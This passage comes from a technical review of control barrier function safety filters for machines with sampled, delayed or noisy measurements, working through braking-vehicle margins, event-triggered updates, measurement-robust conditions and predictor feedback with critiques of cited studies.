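where $G$ bounds the length of the gradient of $h$ and $V$ again bounds the speed of the state. In one period $h$ can change by at most $GVT$. If it is at least $\delta$ at the end, it cannot have been negative earlier in the period.

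A function $h$ for which such a command exists in every state is a zero-order control barrier function. The name refers both to the zero-order hold, which is the engineering term for keeping a command constant between samples, and to the fact that the condition contains no derivatives. The second property removes a difficulty with ordinary barrier functions. The relative degree of $h$ is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears. For a vehicle's distance to a wall it is two, which is why the distance alone could not serve as an ordinary barrier function. The distance at the next sample, however, does contain the command:

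$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_kT - \tfrac{1}{2}u_kT^2.$$

This works only if the prediction method is accurate enough. Forward Euler, the crudest method, moves the vehicle at its old speed for the whole period, so the term with $u_k$ drops out. Tan and colleagues show that the order of a Runge–Kutta method, a standard family of integration methods, must be at least the relative degree. The filter must also add a bound on the prediction error to $\delta$. For a fourth-order method, that error shrinks with the fifth power of $T$. The approach also covers constraints that depend on the command itself, such as a limit on how sharply a robot on a slope can turn at a given speed without tipping over.

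Even without using the relative degree, the designer has to build the stopping distance into $h$ or show in some other way that a safe command always exists. At $T = 0.1$ seconds, braking at 5 m/s² shifts the vehicle's next position by only 2.5 cm. If $h$ were the distance to the wall alone and $c$ were 1, the filter would accept a speed of 10 m/s at 5 m from the wall, where the vehicle already needs 10 m to stop. The definition excludes this $h$ because no available command would satisfy the condition near the wall.

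$\delta$ can be as excessive as the earlier margins. For the braking vehicle at 10 m/s, $GVT$ is about 2.6 m. With $c = 1$, the filter would allow full acceleration only once $h$ reaches 4.2 m, and the actual loss accounts for just 1.62 m of that. In this example $h$ never rises during a hold, so its lowest value is the one at the end. The simulation already gives that value, so a $\delta$ of zero would be safe. In one of their examples, Tan and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 for a point mass that starts at a speed of 2 and has to stay below position 10. With $T = 0.1$ and the position as the only constraint, the starting speed alone requires a $\delta$ of at least 0.2. The simulated mass stayed within its limit, but their theorem doesn't cover that run.

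*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) extends the zero-order condition to moving obstacles and to models with bounded errors. In these methods the condition is often nonlinear in the command, so the filter may need a slower solver than it would for a quadratic program. Tan and colleagues also suggest running many simulations in parallel in a physics engine and choosing the best safe command among them. This suits machines that simple equations can't describe, but the data can go out of date during the search, as with the camera-based filter that scored 200 candidates.

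### Treating the hold as a disturbance

Engineers often ignore what happens between samples and sample quickly, assuming that any safety violation will then be small. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, work out when this assumption is correct. They start from a controller that would be safe if it updated continuously and treat the difference between the sampled state and the present state, $e = x(t_k) - x(t)$, as a disturbance. Input-to-state safety is the property that a small disturbance can push a system only a little way out of its safe set.

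If the controller's output changes by at most $L_u$ per unit of state, the held command differs from the right one by at most $L_u\lVert e\rVert$. The command affects $\dot h$ with a strength of at most $\lambda$, and $\lVert e\rVert$ is at most $VT$. Therefore

$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\alpha(h) - \lambda L_u V T.$$

With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the right-hand side is non-negative at $h = -b$ if $T \le \gamma b/(\lambda L_u V)$. A sampling period this short guarantees that $h$ never falls below $-b$. The designer can choose the largest acceptable violation $b$ and calculate the period from it, but halving $b$ requires sampling twice as often.

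Bahati and colleagues also show how to avoid violations of the original set. They add a push in the direction that increases $h$, with a strength of $1/\varepsilon$. The original set is then safe for every sampling period below

$$\frac{\mu}{V(\varepsilon L_u + M)},$$

where $\mu$ is the least influence that the command has on $\dot h$ near the boundary and $M$ bounds how quickly this influence varies with the state. They tested the adjusted controller on a simulated 1,650 kg car that wanted to drive at 22 m/s behind another car at about 14 m/s. The car kept a safe distance at the faster sampling rates but not at the slower ones. The formula gives a rate that is certainly fast enough, but Bahati and colleagues concede that its constants are hard to find and the result conservative, since it assumes that the state always moves away from the last sample as fast as it can.

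The constant $L_u$ is a problem for learned policies because it describes the whole controller, including the nominal policy behind the filter. For a neural network, $L_u$ may be very large or unknown, and the guaranteed sampling period may be too short to be useful. The margins of Breeden and colleagues and the zero-order condition avoid this problem because they hold for any command within the motors' limits.

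### Updating only when the command wears out

A fixed sampling period has to be short enough for the worst case. Event-triggered control instead monitors the state and replaces the command only when the old one is about to stop being safe. In Bahati and colleagues' version, the controller computes a new command when the slack in the barrier condition, $\dot h(x,u_k) + \alpha'(h(x))$, falls to zero, where $u_k$ is the held command and $\alpha'$ is slightly more permissive than the $\alpha$ used to design the controller. Running this trigger requires none of the constants in the formula above, and a command can be held for a long time when the state is far from the boundary.

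Event-triggered sampling may require updates faster than any computer can deliver them. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Ong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this happens even though the system stays safe. A point circles the origin at one radian per second while the controller lets it drift slowly outwards. The safe set is the disc of radius 1, with $h = 1 - \lVert x\rVert^2$, and a new sample is due when the error $\lVert e\rVert$ reaches a fixed fraction of $h$.

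As the point approaches the edge of the disc, $h$ and the permitted error both shrink towards zero. But the point keeps circling at a speed of about 1, so the error still grows by about one unit per second. The time until the next update therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $h$, with no minimum. If the permitted error is a quarter of $h$, the updates are about 2.5 ms apart at $h = 0.01$ and 25 microseconds apart at $h = 0.0001$.

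Engineers had successfully used similar triggers to steer systems towards a resting point. Such systems slow down as they approach that point, so the error grows more slowly as the trigger becomes stricter. But a machine can move along the edge of a safe set at full speed, as a drone might when flying along a wall.

Taylor and colleagues restore a minimum gap between updates by requiring the controller to achieve $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h) + m$ when there is no error, where $m$ is a reserve. The trigger can then tolerate some error even at the boundary, and updates are at least $\sigma m/(L_e V)$ apart. Here $\sigma$ is the share of the reserve given to the trigger, and $L_e$ bounds how much each unit of error can reduce $\dot h$. A controller without such a reserve gains one if the designer accepts a slightly larger safe set, $h \ge -b$. In the example, letting the point reach a radius of 1.005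 gives $b = 0.01$ and guarantees a gap of about 4 ms. Bahati and colleagues obtain a minimum gap on the original set by adding their push towards higher $h$.

Some event-triggered methods lack a proof of a minimum time between updates. The safety theorem in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) assumes that the update times go to infinity. This rules out infinitely many updates in a finite time, but the gaps between updates could still shrink towards zero.

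Event-triggering reduces the number of commands sent but still needs fresh measurements at all times, because the trigger continuously compares the held command with the present state. If the camera image is 71 ms old, the trigger fires 71 ms late.

### When no command passes

Every margin reduces the set of commands the filter can choose from, and it can leave none. In Liu and colleagues' obstacle test, a curvature margin with local bounds kept the robot off the obstacle where the ordinary condition had failed. But when the robot started out heading towards the obstacle, the quadratic program soon had no solution. The program also failed at larger starting angles, because the requirement to reach the target in time had also become stricter.

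Liu and colleagues therefore let the filter relax the condition when necessary. Normally the barrier value may fall only by a certain proportion in each period. The relaxed filter lets it fall as far as zero at the next sample and keeps the full curvature margin. At its loosest, this is the condition of Breeden and colleagues with $\gamma = 1/T$, applied to a barrier value that also depends on the robot's speed. The relaxed filter reached the target safely from every starting angle they tested. In other situations there could still be no solution, because the motors' force is limited.

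Chaubey and colleagues' filter keeps $h$ non-negative during any period for which it finds a command, but they acknowledge that they have not proved it will find one for the next period. It always found one in their tests. A proof would need a command at the boundary of the safe set that makes $h$ rise by more than the margin requires. Designing $h$ to increase this excess shrinks the safe set.

The braking vehicle has no reserve, because full braking keeps $h$ constant. In the last 2.4 cm, even full braking fails the tightened condition. A designer could create a reserve by calculating the stopping distance for braking at 4 m/s² when the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s². Full braking would then satisfy the curvature condition at any speed above about 1 m/s, but at 10 m/s the vehicle would have to stay 12.5 m from the wall, where 10 m is physically enough. The vehicle can avoid this extra distance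 by braking fully whenever the program has no solution, which is safe because $h$ does not fall during the hold. Many other machines lack such a command, because the right evasive manoeuvre changes with the state. For example, a robot turning away from a round obstacle can turn back into it if it holds the same turn for too long.

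## Safety margins for old measurements

A filter can treat an old measurement as a present one that contains an error. If the state moves at a speed of at most $V$, the present state lies within a distance $V\tau$ of a measurement of age $\tau$, and a command that is safe for every state in that range is safe now. If the sensor can also be wrong by up to $e_0$, the range grows to $e_0 + V\tau$.

The designer needs only a top speed $V$ and a maximum age. As in the sampled-data margins, $V$ covers every command the motors can carry out. It can also cover another car if the designer knows that car's top speed. The maximum age has to include the hold. For the first robot arm in the earlier table, the maximum age was 171 ms, so at 1 m/s the arm's hand could be 17 cm from the position the filter uses.

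### A margin for the braking vehicle

The vehicle that hit the wall with data 0.2 seconds old can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². Suppose the filter reads a speed $v$. In the worst case the policy has accelerated ever since, so the vehicle has travelled $v\tau + 1.5\tau^2$ metres, and its stopping distance has grown from $v^2/10$ to $(v+3\tau)^2/10$. Together these reduce $h$ by

$$(v\tau + 1.5\tau^2) + (0.6v\tau + 0.9\tau^2) = 1.6\,v\tau + 2.4\,\tau^2.$$

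At a measured speed of 10 m/s, the margin is $16\tau + 2.4\tau^2$ metres, or 3.30 m for a delay of 0.2 seconds. The filter now brakes fully once the measured $h$ falls to 3.30 m, at a measured distance of 13.30 m instead of 10 m. If the policy did accelerate during the delay, the vehicle is actually 11.24 m from the wall and moving at 10.6 m/s, and it stops just as it reaches the wall.

With a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, the data are 0.3 seconds old by the time the next command can act, and the margin rises to 5.02 m. Adding the 3.30 m for the delay to the 1.62 m for the hold from the previous section would give only 4.92 m, which is too small because the vehicle has already sped up by the time the hold begins. A margin 10 cm too short would let the vehicle hit the wall at about 1 m/s.

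Whenever the worst case does not happen, the margin makes the vehicle stop farther from the wall than necessary. With continuous updates, a vehicle that kept its speed during the delay stops 1.30 m from the wall, and one that was already braking stops 3.30 m away.

Rules for automated driving use the same reasoning. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a safe distance between two cars in the same lane as part of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety framework. The rear car has a response time before it starts to brake. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the framework allows any behaviour during that time, so the distance has to be long enough even if the rear car accelerates at the maximum rate. For a stationary car ahead and the figures above, the rule also gives 13.30 m.

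### The measurement-robust condition

For the vehicle, the worst case is easy to find by hand. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) derive a margin for plants in general. They were motivated by camera-based estimates, in which a learned model infers the state from an image with a small error.

The slack in the barrier condition has a part that does not depend on the command and a part that does:

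$$\varphi(x,u) = p(x) + q(x)\,u, \qquad p = \nabla h\cdot f + \alpha(h), \qquad q = \nabla h\cdot g.$$

Suppose that $p$ changes by at most $L_p$ and $q$ by at most $L_q$ for each unit by which the state changes. If the true state lies within $\epsilon$ of the estimate $\hat{x}$, the true slack is smaller than the estimated slack by at most $\epsilon(L_p + L_q\lVert u\rVert)$. The filter therefore requires

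$$p(\hat{x}) + q(\hat{x})\,u \ \ge\ \epsilon\,\big(L_p + L_q\lVert u\rVert\big).$$

A function $h$ is a measurement-robust control barrier function if such a command exists for every possible estimate. For data of age $\tau$, $\epsilon$ becomes $V\tau$.

The term with $\lVert u\rVert$ is there because an error in the state also makes the effect of the command uncertain. For example, swerving hard to the right helps avoid an obstacle on the left, but could cause a collision if the obstacle is actually on the right. The sampled-data margin $LVT$ was the same for all commands, but here a small command needs a smaller margin than a large one. The condition is no longer linear in $u$, but it remains convex, so a standard solver can still find the nearest safe command.

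The proof requires a bound $\epsilon$ that holds for every measurement. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning research usually bounds the average error instead. They also assume that each measurement belongs to exactly one state and that the error is a fixed function of that state. With delay, the error is no longer a fixed function of the state, because a car can reach the same position and speed by braking or by accelerating, and its old readings differ between the two cases. The inequality still holds, because its derivation uses only the distance between the estimate and the true state, but $V\tau$ must bound that distance in every component of the state, including speed.

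Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. When they subtracted 0.2 from every pitch measurement, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 images estimated the pitch from a camera. In the robust filter's run, the largest error was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between grid points, which can miss the steepest slope. The runs therefore support the method but did not strictly meet the theorem's conditions.

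A second simulation more closely resembles delay. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) simulated a Segway driving towards a line it must not cross, at a desired speed of 1 m/s and with a measured position always 0.4 m behind the true one. At that speed, a position reading 0.4 seconds old would have the same error. The ordinary filter let the Segway cross the line after three seconds, while the robust one kept it from crossing. They then ran the method on a real Segway with a stereo camera, the first hardware test of a robust filter of this kind.

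An ordinary filter can fail at much shorter actual delays. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020), a simulated Segway had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. The ordinary filter kept it within that limit at 40 commands per second, but failed at 20 per second or with an input delay of 30 ms.

### How old is too old

The robust condition can rule out every command. If $\epsilon L_q$ exceeds the length of $q(\hat{x})$, a stronger command adds more uncertainty than safety, and the plant has to be safe without any help from the motors. Dean and colleagues turn this into a limit on the error. With $\epsilon = V\tau$, it becomes a limit on the age of the data:

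$$\tau \ <\ \frac{1}{V}\,\max\left\{\frac{\lVert q(\hat{x})\rVert}{L_q},\ \frac{p(\hat{x})}{L_p}\right\}.$$

A small robot sets its velocity directly and must not touch a round post of radius $r$. If $h$ is the distance to the post's surface and $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the possible position error $V\tau$ must satisfy $V\tau < \max\{r, h\}$. This condition is easy to meet far from the post. At the post's edge, the error must be smaller than the radius, so for a post of radius 5 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s, the data must be less than 50 ms old. With older data, the robot could be on either side of the post, and the velocity that moves it away from the post in one case would move it towards the post in the other. This conflict affects any filter with partial information, as a later section explains.

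The 50 ms limit also assumes that the robot can retreat as fast as necessary. If it can't exceed 1 m/s and $\gamma$ is 5 per second, the limit at the measured edge of the post falls to 40 ms. Dean and colleagues give a stricter version that covers every reading the robot could receive near its true position. It halves the permitted error, which would leave 25 ms before accounting for the robot's maximum speed.

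The general condition is also much more cautious than the margin for the braking vehicle. At a measured 10 m/s, with data 0.2 seconds old and $\gamma = 1$ per second, even full braking satisfies the condition only if the measured $h$ is at least about 10 m, three times the 3.30 m that the vehicle needs. Raising $\gamma$ can't bring this minimum below about 5.5 m. The general condition combines the largest possible error with the steepest slopes, and it allows for errors in every direction, even toward combinations of distance and speed that the vehicle could not have reached.

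Dean and colleagues suggest a slack variable, which lets the program violate the condition in exchange for a large penalty. The program then always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe. Cosner and colleagues limit the safe set to states from which a backup controller can reach a known safe region in a fixed time. The backup controller's own command always satisfies the condition when measurements are exact, but when they contain errors, the definition only requires that some command satisfies it, so the designer still has to check that one exists. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that such a command exists when the motors have limited force and the estimation error has a known bound.

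Other methods change the margin. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), the designer tunes two parameters instead of calculating Lipschitz constants. The original set stays invariant for small errors, but large parameter values make the command jump when the state changes slightly. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) adds that these parameters do not adapt to the size of the error, so violations are possible.

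Rober and colleagues propose using the worst case for $p$ but calculating $q$, the effect of the command, only at the estimate. This keeps the robot from getting stuck in front of the post, because the filter uses the side on which the estimate places the robot. That side may be wrong, so the filter must then check that its command is safe for all possible states. If the check fails, safety is not guaranteed. Their second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee. It steered a four-legged robot through obstacles despite position drift that caused the robot to collide when it used an ordinary filter.

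### Small aircraft with degraded satellite navigation

A worst-case state can also go to the policy instead of the filter. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two uses for delivery drones, whose satellite positions can be wrong by tens of metres between tall buildings. Each drone follows a fixed route, receives the broadcast positions and speeds of its neighbours, and decides once a second whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with accurate positions throughout.

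In the simulation, an adversary shifts the observations so that drones appear farther apart and less likely to meet. The severity $R$ runs from 0 to 1. At $R = 1$, positions can be wrong by 60 m along each axis and speeds by 2 m/s. The filter has no access to $R$, so it uses an assumed value, $R_{\max}$. For $R_{\max} = 0.7$, it shifts the observed position of each drone in a pair 42 m towards the other along each axis and changes their observed speeds by 1.4 m/s so that they appear to close faster.

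This formula does not always give the worst case. As printed, it shifts the drones by the full 42 m even if their positions along one axis are nearly the same. They then swap sides and can appear farther apart along that axis than they were measured to be. Unless the simulation code prevents this, some of the states the policy receives are less dangerous than intended.

One version, the action filter, applies a discrete-time barrier condition to the three possible actions in the worst-case state. The other, the observation filter, gives the worst-case state to the unchanged policy and carries out the resulting action. Zongo and Wei simulated about 65 drones per episode on crossing and merging routes, with 100 episodes for each setting. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 m. The table gives the number of near mid-air collisions per episode for the observation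 filter with $R_{\max} = 0.7$.

| Severity $R$ | Without filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei report that the collision rate fell on average from 0.24 to 0.02, or by about 90%. With accurate positions ($R = 0$), the filter seems to make things worse, with a collision rate of 0.08 against 0.02 without it. That is eight collisions against two in 100 episodes, so the difference could be chance. Zongo and Wei attribute the rise to excessive caution, and the even more cautious setting $R_{\max} = 1$ also did worse than no filter at $R = 0$. Assuming too little error, with $R_{\max} = 0.1$, left the collision rate close to that of the unfiltered policy once $R$ reached 0.25.

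The action filter brought no measurable improvement for any value of $R_{\max}$. Its results depended on how heavily its barrier function weighted the closing speed between two drones. Collision rates were moderate at the lowest weight, close to those of the unfiltered policy at ten times that weight, and higher than with no filter at twenty times. The observation filter did about equally well at every weight. Zongo and Wei argue that the action filter checks only one second ahead and interrupts manoeuvres that the policy had planned over several steps. They still credit it with a formal guarantee that the observation filter lacks. But near-collisions continued even though the action filter almost always found an action that met its condition, so at least one assumption behind the guarantee must have failed in this traffic. One candidate is the assumption that the other drone will keep its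 speed for the next second.

The average minimum separation grew from 250 m to 375 m. Zongo and Wei expect earlier and more frequent slowing to lengthen flights and reduce the number of drones the airspace can handle, but they did not measure either effect. They list further limits: the headings were always correct, $R_{\max}$ has to cover the real error, and the policy has to respond sensibly to traffic that may not have appeared in its training. They did not compare their filter with other kinds of runtime protection.

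The study tests errors in position and speed, but not delay. Its method for building a worst-case state can also be applied to delay, because late data produce a position error. A drone cruising at 20 m/s covers 42 m in 2.1 seconds. The speed allowance would be exceeded sooner, since a single decision changes a drone's speed by 2.57 m/s and the filter allows for only 1.4 m/s. The collision figures do not apply to delay, because the simulation did not include a policy reacting late to its own earlier decisions, which can cause the kind of overshoot described for the cart.

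The observation filter also depends on a policy that is already safe when its data are correct, which a conventional safety filter does not assume. Feeding a worst-case state to an untrustworthy policy would provide no protection.

### How much of the margin is necessary

The usual objection to worst-case margins is that they may make a robot stop in front of a gap it could easily fit through. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports up to 68.5% less conservatism than a measurement-robust baseline, with no collisions.

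The thesis measures conservatism as the width of the opening at which the robot gets stuck, minus the robot's diagonal of 1.41 m. Averaged over three runs, this extra clearance fell by 68.5%, from 1.08 m to 0.34 m, in a simulated room full of obstacles, and from 0.97 m to 0.34 m in a corridor with progressively narrower gaps. The improved robot reached its goal in both worlds. In the corridor, 0.34 m is the clearance of the narrowest gap, so the percentage reduction there depends on the course as well as the method.

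The baseline was also easy to beat because it used the largest error and the steepest slopes found anywhere in the environment at every position. Replacing only the global error bound with a local one, which is smaller where sensors cover the area well, reduced the clearance in the cluttered room to 0.41 m. This change alone gave about nine-tenths of the total improvement, but the robot still did not reach its goal.

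The remaining improvement weakens the guarantee. The full method estimates slopes separately for each part of the map and, when the robot gets stuck, ignores the steepest ones and lowers the speed limit. Van Dolderen claims the worst-case guarantee only when the filter ignores no slopes, and even then the slopes are estimated from sampled points. The error bound also covers only 99.7% of readings under the thesis's assumptions, so at 50 readings a second, independent errors would exceed it about once every seven seconds. When van Dolderen raised the maximum noise by 50%, the robot got stuck again.

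A local error bound is easier to justify for delay, because the error depends on how fast the machine has been moving. The margin for the braking vehicle already uses the measured speed. At a delay of 0.2 seconds, that margin is 3.30 m at 10 m/s, while a single margin for all speeds up to 30 m/s would be 9.70 m. A robot that slows from 1 m/s to 0.2 m/s before a narrow gap reduces its position error from 20 cm to 4 cm, once it no longer uses data from before it slowed down. In van Dolderen's model, slowing down does not reduce ordinary sensor noise.

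Even a local margin covers the worst case for commands that the filter itself sent. If the filter records those commands, it can use them to predict the present state, and the margin then has to cover only the prediction error, as in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026).

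## Predicting the state the command will meet

Control engineers call prediction from recorded commands predictor feedback. It can save much of the distance that a margin costs.

In the braking example, with data 0.2 seconds old and a measured speed of 10 m/s, the margin made the filter brake fully at a measured distance of 13.30 m. A filter that uses the recent commands can often brake later. The table gives the measured distance at which each filter first commands full braking.

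| Commands since the measurement | With margin | With prediction | Distance saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 13.30 m | 13.30 m | 0 m |
| Keep speed | 13.30 m | 12.00 m | 1.30 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 13.30 m | 10.00 m | 3.30 m |

Prediction saves no distance if the policy did accelerate, because the margin already allows for that acceleration. Otherwise, it saves more distance as the delay grows. With data one second old, the margin would be 18.4 m, and a vehicle that had kept its speed would stop 8.4 m short of the wall.

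### From the old state to the predicted one

Suppose each command takes effect after an input delay $\tau$:

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t)) + g(x(t))\,u(t-\tau).$$

A command computed at time $t$ first acts at time $t+\tau$. The state it will meet is

$$x_p(t) = x(t+\tau) = x(t) + \int_0^{\tau}\Big[f(x(t+s)) + g(x(t+s))\,u(t+s-\tau)\Big]\,ds.$$

The filter issued every command in this integral before time $t$, so it can calculate $x_p$ by simulating the model in small steps. For a linear plant, $\dot{x}(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t-\tau)$, there is an explicit formula:

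$$x_p(t) = e^{A\tau}x(t) + \int_0^{\tau} e^{A(\tau-s)}B\,u(t+s-\tau)\,ds.$$

If the measurement is also late, the simulation starts from the older state and covers both delays. In the braking example, it starts at 10 m and 10 m/s, applies the recorded 0.2 seconds of acceleration and gives 7.94 m and 10.6 m/s, the true present values. The old reading gave $h = 0$, but the predicted state gives $h = -3.30$ m. A filter with prediction would have avoided this state by braking earlier.

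Differentiating $x_p$ gives

$$\dot{x}_p(t) = f(x_p(t)) + g(x_p(t))\,u(t).$$

This equation contains no delay, because the new command acts on the predicted state at once. The filter can therefore impose the ordinary barrier condition there:

$$\dot{h}(x_p,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x_p)).$$

The condition is still linear in $u$, so the filter solves the same quadratic program as before, and the only extra work is the simulation. For the cart that approaches a wall at a speed proportional to its distance, exact prediction removes the limit $\gamma\tau \le 1/e$. After the first delay, the distance shrinks exponentially and stays positive, however long the delay.

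Molnar and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose that $h$ is a control barrier function for the delayed plant, the prediction is exact, and the commands issued before the start keep the state in the safe set for the first $\tau$ seconds. Then any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the barrier condition at the predicted state keeps the system in the safe set from then on. The proof is short because the predicted state obeys an equation without delay, so the ordinary theorem applies to it, and the real state passes through the same values $\tau$ seconds later.

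The nominal policy does not need to use the prediction. A neural network can keep computing commands from old images while the filter checks each command against the predicted state.

The filter predicts the state up to the moment the new command takes effect. A sampled-data condition then has to cover the period during which that command is held constant. For the first robot arm in the earlier table, the filter would predict 71 ms ahead and add a safety margin for the 100 ms hold.

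### The first delay interval

For the first $\tau$ seconds, the machine carries out commands that the filter did not choose, and the theorem assumes that these commands are safe. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* starts the list of past commands with zeros, so the machine must stay safe without any input until the first real command arrives. If it can't, no filter can keep it safe. For example, if a vehicle is 10 m from a wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s and still accelerating when the filter is switched on, it will hit the wall if $\tau$ is 1 s or more.

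The same interval occurs at start-up and whenever the filter receives information about a new danger. If a sensor detects a person on the road, a vehicle at 10 m/s travels another 2 m before any command based on that detection takes effect. The sensor's range has to include those 2 m, because prediction cannot change commands that have already been sent.

A machine with several actuators may regain control sooner if some respond faster than others. Abel (2022), in *Safety-Critical Control of Nonlinear Systems*, develops filters that use the faster inputs to keep the system safe until the slower ones respond. In one simulation, where the longer delay was five times the shorter one, the new filter kept the state within its limits using only the faster input, whereas a filter that relied on both inputs let it leave. In another, a moving vehicle avoided an obstacle that appeared in its path when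 using the new filter, but hit it when using the other filter.

### Nonlinear plants and slow motors

In 2018, Mrdjan Jankovic derived barrier conditions for linear plants with input delay. Two years later, Singletary, Chen and Ames extended the idea to nonlinear plants in the sampled-data paper just mentioned. They argue that engineers can usually measure an input delay easily, so it is wasteful to make a filter robust to every possible delay.

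Their filter also does not need a ready-made barrier function, which is hard to find for a nonlinear machine. It instead uses a backup controller of the kind described in the previous section. The delay is $n$ sampling periods, so the filter stores the last $n$ commands. At each step it simulates the stored commands to find the state in which the new command will act. From there it simulates the backup manoeuvre and chooses a command that keeps this manoeuvre safe. It then adds the new command to the list and deletes the oldest. If the delay is not a whole number of periods, the designer treats the difference as an additional error in the state.

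The paper proves that this procedure is safe with an exact model. The procedure is also safe with an inexact model if the prediction error stays within a known set and the filter checks its condition for the whole set.

In the simulated Segway test described earlier, an ordinary filter failed with an input delay of 30 ms, but the robust filter kept the Segway within its limit. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of prediction, because the robust filter also allowed for the hold and for errors in the state estimate. The robust filter checked only the ten points of the backup path closest to the limit.

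A motor usually builds up force gradually instead of waiting and then responding all at once. Engineers often describe this with a first-order lag, in which the actual acceleration $a$ approaches the command $u$ according to $\dot{a} = (u-a)/\xi$. Chen, Molnar and Orosz, in *Lag-Compensating Control Barrier Functions for Feasible Safety-critical Control*, show that a linear plant then needs neither a simulation nor a list of past commands. The quantity

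$$\hat{x} = x + \xi\dot{x}$$

obeys exactly the equation that the plant would obey without lag, so the filter can use $h(\hat{x})$ as its barrier function. For the braking vehicle with a lag of 0.2 seconds, $\hat{x}$ is 8.0 m and 10.6 m/s, almost the same as the prediction for a delay of 0.2 seconds. The filter does need to know the actual acceleration, and $h$ has to satisfy a curvature condition if the original safe set is to stay invariant too. A barrier function based on stopping distance satisfies it.

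Chen and colleagues also prove that a filter that stays within the motor's limits when there is no lag still does so when there is lag. In their simulation of a vehicle with a lag of 0.5 seconds and acceleration limits of 8 m/s² in each direction, their filter stayed within the limits. A more common design, which adds a derivative of $h$ to the condition, also kept the vehicle safe but commanded braking beyond the limit.

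### Predicting the surroundings

If the wall in the braking example were an obstacle that could move at up to 2 m/s, it could come 0.4 m closer during the 0.2-second delay. The filter needs a 0.4 m margin for this movement, even if it has an exact record of its own commands. The barrier function must also allow for the obstacle's movement while the vehicle brakes, but this would be necessary even without the delay.

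Molnar and colleagues account for such movement with an environmental control barrier function, $H(x,e)$, where $e$ is the state of the surroundings. Its rate of change has an extra term for their movement:

$$\nabla_x H\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \nabla_e H\cdot\dot{e} \ \ge\ -\alpha(H(x,e)).$$

With an input delay, the filter evaluates this condition at the predicted states of the machine and its surroundings. If both predictions are exact, the earlier theorem still applies. Otherwise, the designer has to bound the errors in $e$ and $\dot{e}$ and tighten the condition by their worst-case effect, as in the previous section.

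Molnar and colleagues tested this in the cruise-control simulation described earlier, in which a one-second delay made an ordinary filter let the automated car exceed the speed limit for its gap to the car in front. A second filter predicted the automated car's state from its past commands and assumed that the car in front would keep its speed. With this filter, the automated car stayed within the limit until the car in front braked at 2 m/s².

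A third filter allowed for braking of up to $\bar{a} = 2.5$ m/s² by the car in front. After a delay $\tau$, the predicted speed of that car can be too high by up to $\bar{a}\tau$ and its predicted position too far ahead by up to $\bar{a}\tau^2/2$. For a delay of one second, these errors are 2.5 m/s and 1.25 m. With an allowance for them, the automated car stayed within the limit throughout, but it kept a longer gap, by about 2.1 m behind a car travelling at constant speed.

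Their second example was a detailed simulation of a Ninebot Segway with an input delay of 0.1 seconds. The Segway was meant to drive at 1 m/s, and a round obstacle at the height of its tip moved towards it at 0.5 m/s. Without prediction, the filter gave much larger commands than it would have with no delay, and the Segway still hit the obstacle. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that treating the obstacle as larger could have prevented the collision, but the proof for the undelayed filter would no longer apply.

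With prediction, the Segway backed away to make room and then leaned forward to pass under the obstacle, whereas without delay it had leaned backwards. Both manoeuvres resulted from the barrier condition rather than from explicit programming.

The Segway test was fairly easy because the prediction error was small. The filter predicted the Segway's own motion perfectly and underestimated the obstacle's speed by 0.05 m/s, which gives a position error of 5 mm over 0.1 seconds. The designers allowed for 5.5 mm. A pedestrian who can stop or turn would require a far larger allowance. The cruise-control example better shows the drawback of allowing for prediction error, although its filter was also given the other car's exact current position and speed. Neither example limited the command, so neither shows whether a real motor could have carried it out.

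### When the model is wrong

When a filter uses the machine's own model to predict its movement, the prediction error is often much smaller than the movement itself. Suppose the vehicle in the braking example accelerates at 3.5 m/s² when the model predicts 3 m/s². After 0.2 seconds, it is 1 cm closer to the wall and 0.1 m/s faster than predicted. Its stopping distance is 21 cm longer, so the filter overestimates $h$ by about 0.22 m. A margin of 0.22 m covers this error, compared with 3.30 m without prediction. If the wall is replaced by an obstacle that can move toward the vehicle at 2 m/s, the margin becomes 0.62 m with prediction and 3.70 m without it.

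An error in the list of commands can have a larger effect. If a braking command never reached the motors and the vehicle kept its speed, the filter overestimates $h$ by 2 m. The list therefore has to contain the commands the machine actually carried out, so the filter needs confirmation that they arrived.

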